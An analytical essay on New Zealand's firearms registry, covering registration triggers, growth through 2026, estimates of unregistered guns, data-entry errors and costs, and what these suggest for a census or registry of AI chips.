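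From June 2025, buying ammunition also required people to register their guns, including those who had owned the same guns for years and had no plans to move or buy more. Nicole McKee, the associate justice minister, had wanted to wait until December 2026. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Purchase of ammunition as an activating circumstance* gives building trust in the registry as the main reason for the proposed delay. Her coalition partners refused, according to the ACT Party's *ACT invokes agree to disagree on firearms registry review*.

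### The count after three years

About 10,000 owners registered in the first three months, according to Scoop's *10,000th Person Signs Up To The Firearms Registry*. By mid-January 2024 the registry listed more than 100,000 guns, and close to 10% of licence holders had signed up (RNZ's *100,000 guns put on Firearms Registry* (2024)). The later figures in the table come from the police and from the regulator's updates, including the Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2025) and *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026).

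| Date | Owners registered | Share of licence holders | Guns registered | Guns added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 10,044 | 4% | 47,162 | 16,000 |
| January 2024 | – | Almost 10% | Over 100,000 | 15,000 |
| May 2025 | 81,400 | 36% | 400,143 | 19,000 |
| October 2025 | – | – | 549,799 | 25,000 |
| December 2025 | – | – | 584,101 | 17,000 |
| June 2026 | 138,115 | 63% | 683,435 | 17,000 |
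| August 2026 | 153,311 | 70% | 715,982 | 14,000 |

The registry grew fastest between May and October 2025, when buying ammunition became a trigger for registration. That fits the earlier pattern, since only 29% of the owners registered by May 2025 had signed up without waiting for a trigger (Firearms Safety Authority, 2025).

People who registered most recently seem to own fewer guns. Between 22 June and 31 August 2026, the number of registered owners rose by about 15,200 and the number of guns by about 32,500, or roughly two per new owner, compared with an earlier average of five. Perhaps keen collectors registered first and many of the latecomers own one old rifle or none, though some may not be registering all their guns.

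### How many guns are still missing

New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) projects that the registry will have 1.1 million guns by mid-2028 if it keeps growing at the same rate. That could be too high. About 65,000 licence holders had not registered by the end of August. The total will be about 1.04 million if they have five guns each, or about 850,000 if they have two.

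Official estimates of the number of guns are much higher. *Estimation of Civilian-Held Firearms in New Zealand* (Okur, 2025) compared four earlier estimates, ranging from about 1 million to 1.6 million. Its own estimate, based mainly on import records, is 1,577,553, or 1,561,777 after allowing for guns that people have thrown away or worn out. If that adjusted estimate is right, the registry was only 46% complete in August 2026.

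The allowance looks too small, though, because Okur takes 1% off the total once, while depreciation rates like this normally apply every year. If 1% of the million or so guns that existed in 1997 had gone out of use each year, about 240,000 would be gone by 2024. This alone would lower the estimate to about 1.3 million, and some of the newer guns will have gone out of use too.

Even then, a gap of 200,000 or more guns could remain when the registry is supposed to be complete. Some of those guns will have passed to people without licences, who are not going to register them. Others may no longer exist, and there is no way to tell how many. A chip census based on sales records would have the same trouble with chips scrapped before reporting was required, but the uncertainty should be smaller because most AI chips are less than three years old, whereas Okur's estimate covers guns imported since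 1880.

### One entry in three needed correcting

The registry also contains many honest mistakes. In June 2026 the Firearms Safety Authority said staff had manually corrected or updated about a third of the entries. About 1.7% were duplicates, or more than 11,000 guns. Sometimes a gun's owner and a friend who stored it had both registered it. In other cases, a buyer had entered a registered gun as new instead of recording a transfer. A chip registry could easily get duplicates from colocation, where a data centre and its tenant might both declare the same machines.

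Staff check registry entries against the guns in owners' safes when they visit to renew a licence. Those visits were already happening, so the registry doesn't need a separate inspection programme. A chip registry couldn't rely on similar visits in most countries, because owners don't need a licence to own chips.

The registry cost NZ$10.4 million to set up and was expected to cost almost NZ$9 million to run in 2025–26, according to the Firearms Safety Authority. Setup plus running costs from 2022 to mid-2026 come to about NZ$37 million, or NZ$55 per registered gun. A similar amount per chip would hardly matter to somebody who had paid $25,000 for an H100.

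A Ministry of Justice review in May 2025 concluded that the registry was cost-effective and should continue, and found early signs that it was improving public safety. McKee disagreed. According to RNZ (2025), she called the review's finding that the registry would be justified if it prevented two deaths a year "speculative and unsupported by evidence". She has a point, since that finding is a break-even threshold and not an estimate of how many deaths the registry prevents.

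The regulator reported that around 99% of owners who registered after a trigger did so on time. This figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it excludes anyone who ignored a trigger and never registered.

### Five years is too long for chips

New Zealand is leaving its gun businesses until last. In May 2025 the government gave dealers until June 2027 to register their stock, and the Arms Act 2026 has since moved the deadline to 24 June 2029 so that a new computer system can be ready first. The act took effect on 23 September 2026 (New Zealand Government, *New firearms system takes effect*, 2026). The delay may be tolerable for guns because most belong to individuals, but a chip registry that left the biggest companies until last would miss most of the world's AI compute.

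A government counting chips would start with different information. New Zealand had every licensed owner's name and address but no list of their guns. Chip sellers have sales records, but nobody has a list of current owners, so officials could not write to every owner and see who failed to reply.

They would also have much less time. A rifle can stay in use for decades, so a gun registered in its fifth year may be in the registry for another 50. If AI compute keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about 100-fold in five years. By then, many of the chips that existed when the census started would be scrap.
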